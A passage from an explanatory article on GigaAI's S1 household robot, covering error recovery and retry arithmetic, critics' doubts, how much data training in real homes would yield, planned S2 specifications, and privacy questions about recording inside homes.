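| 40 | 13% | 67% | 90% |

A robot that can recover from mistakes does better than one that makes a fifth as many but cannot recover. Without retries, S1 would need to succeed at 99.7 per cent of steps to finish a 20-step chore 95 per cent of the time.

The retry figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the second try is independent of the first. If S1 misses a glass because its cameras can't see the rim, they probably won't see it the second time either. If retries work only half the time, the 20-step chore succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts instead of 95. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by retrying, such as dropping an egg or spilling a mug of water over clean laundry. And the robot has to notice a mistake before it can retry. If it doesn't notice that it failed to pick up the bread, it may carry out all the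 remaining steps with an empty gripper.

Ye's claim that S1 keeps working when someone disturbs it is about this kind of recovery. A robot that can look again and resume after an interruption has the main ability it needs for long chores. But a deliberate disturbance may be one of the easier things to recover from. When a visitor moves the bread, S1's grasp fails for a reason unrelated to its skill, so the next attempt should succeed about as often as usual. A failure caused by a weakness in the robot, such as trouble with thin spoons, is likely to happen again. GigaAI could show how well S1 recovers by publishing the share of failed steps that S1 notices and the share that it then corrects.

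### The critics and GigaAI's answer

According to eWeek, the designer Mark Rolston told Fast Company that household humanoids in general are little more than showpieces for the rich and "won't get anything done". S1 did make breakfast and do some laundry in the June demonstration, which partly counters his claim but doesn't show that a buyer would get much for about $15,000.

Chen Yingying, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told 房 and colleagues that the biggest technical obstacle is that robots generalise poorly to open, changing surroundings. A robot that sees a half-full glass at the edge of a table, for example, should also infer that the glass is fragile, contains liquid and will fall if knocked. Wu Yiming, who founded the robotics company Tongren Intelligence, doubts that more training data alone will produce this kind of understanding.

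Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the robotics company Moqi, told a forum at the Wuzhen conference in November that the home is the end point for household robots, not the starting point. According to 苏, Huang would first develop their skills in hotels and serviced apartments, where the work is frequent and varied and they can send data back to the developers.

GigaAI replies that S1 has to learn in homes because the difficulties arise there. Zhu told Shen and Du that laboratories are controlled, while real households are messy and constantly changing. Ye told 房 and colleagues that the field lacks both large amounts of data about how the physical world behaves and algorithms that learn efficiently from that data. His solution is to combine a model trained on many kinds of data with reinforcement learning in real homes, so that the robot keeps improving as people use it.

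Robots in 100 homes would produce a modest amount of data. If each worked for two hours a day, together they would record 200 hours a day. At that rate, they would need more than three months to match the 20,536 hours of real-robot recordings behind GigaBrain-0.7, and almost 14 years to reach the million hours of action data that GigaAI wants for GigaBrain-3.

The case for training in real homes therefore depends on how varied the homes are. A hundred different Wuhan homes could give S1 about as wide a range of rooms as the 100 or so training locations that were enough for Physical Intelligence's model. A hundred flats in one housing development would offer much less variety, because such flats often share a floor plan and fitted kitchen. The family trials therefore matter more to GigaAI's argument than the workers' housing does, but there is still no public evidence that these trials have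 begun.

### What S2 was meant to improve

Zhu told Shen and Du that S2 would suit compact kitchens and bathrooms better. The plan is to cut the base's volume by 60 per cent. If every dimension shrank equally, each would be 26 per cent smaller, so a base 75 centimetres wide would shrink to 55. The narrower base might fit through bathroom doors that the wider one could not. This problem would not have shown up in the large model apartment.

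S2 should also reach 2.2 metres from the floor, with a working range 40 per cent wider than S1's. If the 40 per cent refers to height, S1 can reach only about 1.6 metres, slightly below the top of its head. Much of a wardrobe and most wall cupboards would then be out of reach.

A 70 per cent longer battery life would give S2 nearly 14 hours, up from S1's eight. This seems the least urgent change for a family, since a robot can charge while everybody sleeps, but it would help a company that wants to collect data all day. S2 was also due to get better algorithms, which GigaAI has not described.

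### Data from people's homes

Ye told China Daily that GigaAI would collect data while S1 works, with users' informed consent, to check its functions, find faults and improve it. Ye said the company would use the data only for product research and development. That could include training future versions of GigaBrain on video of a family's bedroom. GigaAI has not said how long it keeps the recordings, whether they leave the home, or whether a family can have them deleted. The family's consent also doesn't cover visitors, such as a friend or a neighbour's child.

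X Square has published somewhat more specific rules for its cleaning service. 梁 (2026) reports in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* that the robot stays off unless the customer agrees, and that the company removes identifying details from the images and does not share the data with third parties.

Liu Shaoshan recommends that household robots process as much data as possible on board and collect only what a task requires. Processing data on board fits GigaAI's plan to run GigaBrain on the robot. Limiting collection is harder to reconcile with the trial, because a company that wants varied data from real homes has a reason to record more than the task requires. In its August text, GigaAI presents furniture malls as a partial solution, since their furnished rooms have varied layouts and nobody lives in them.
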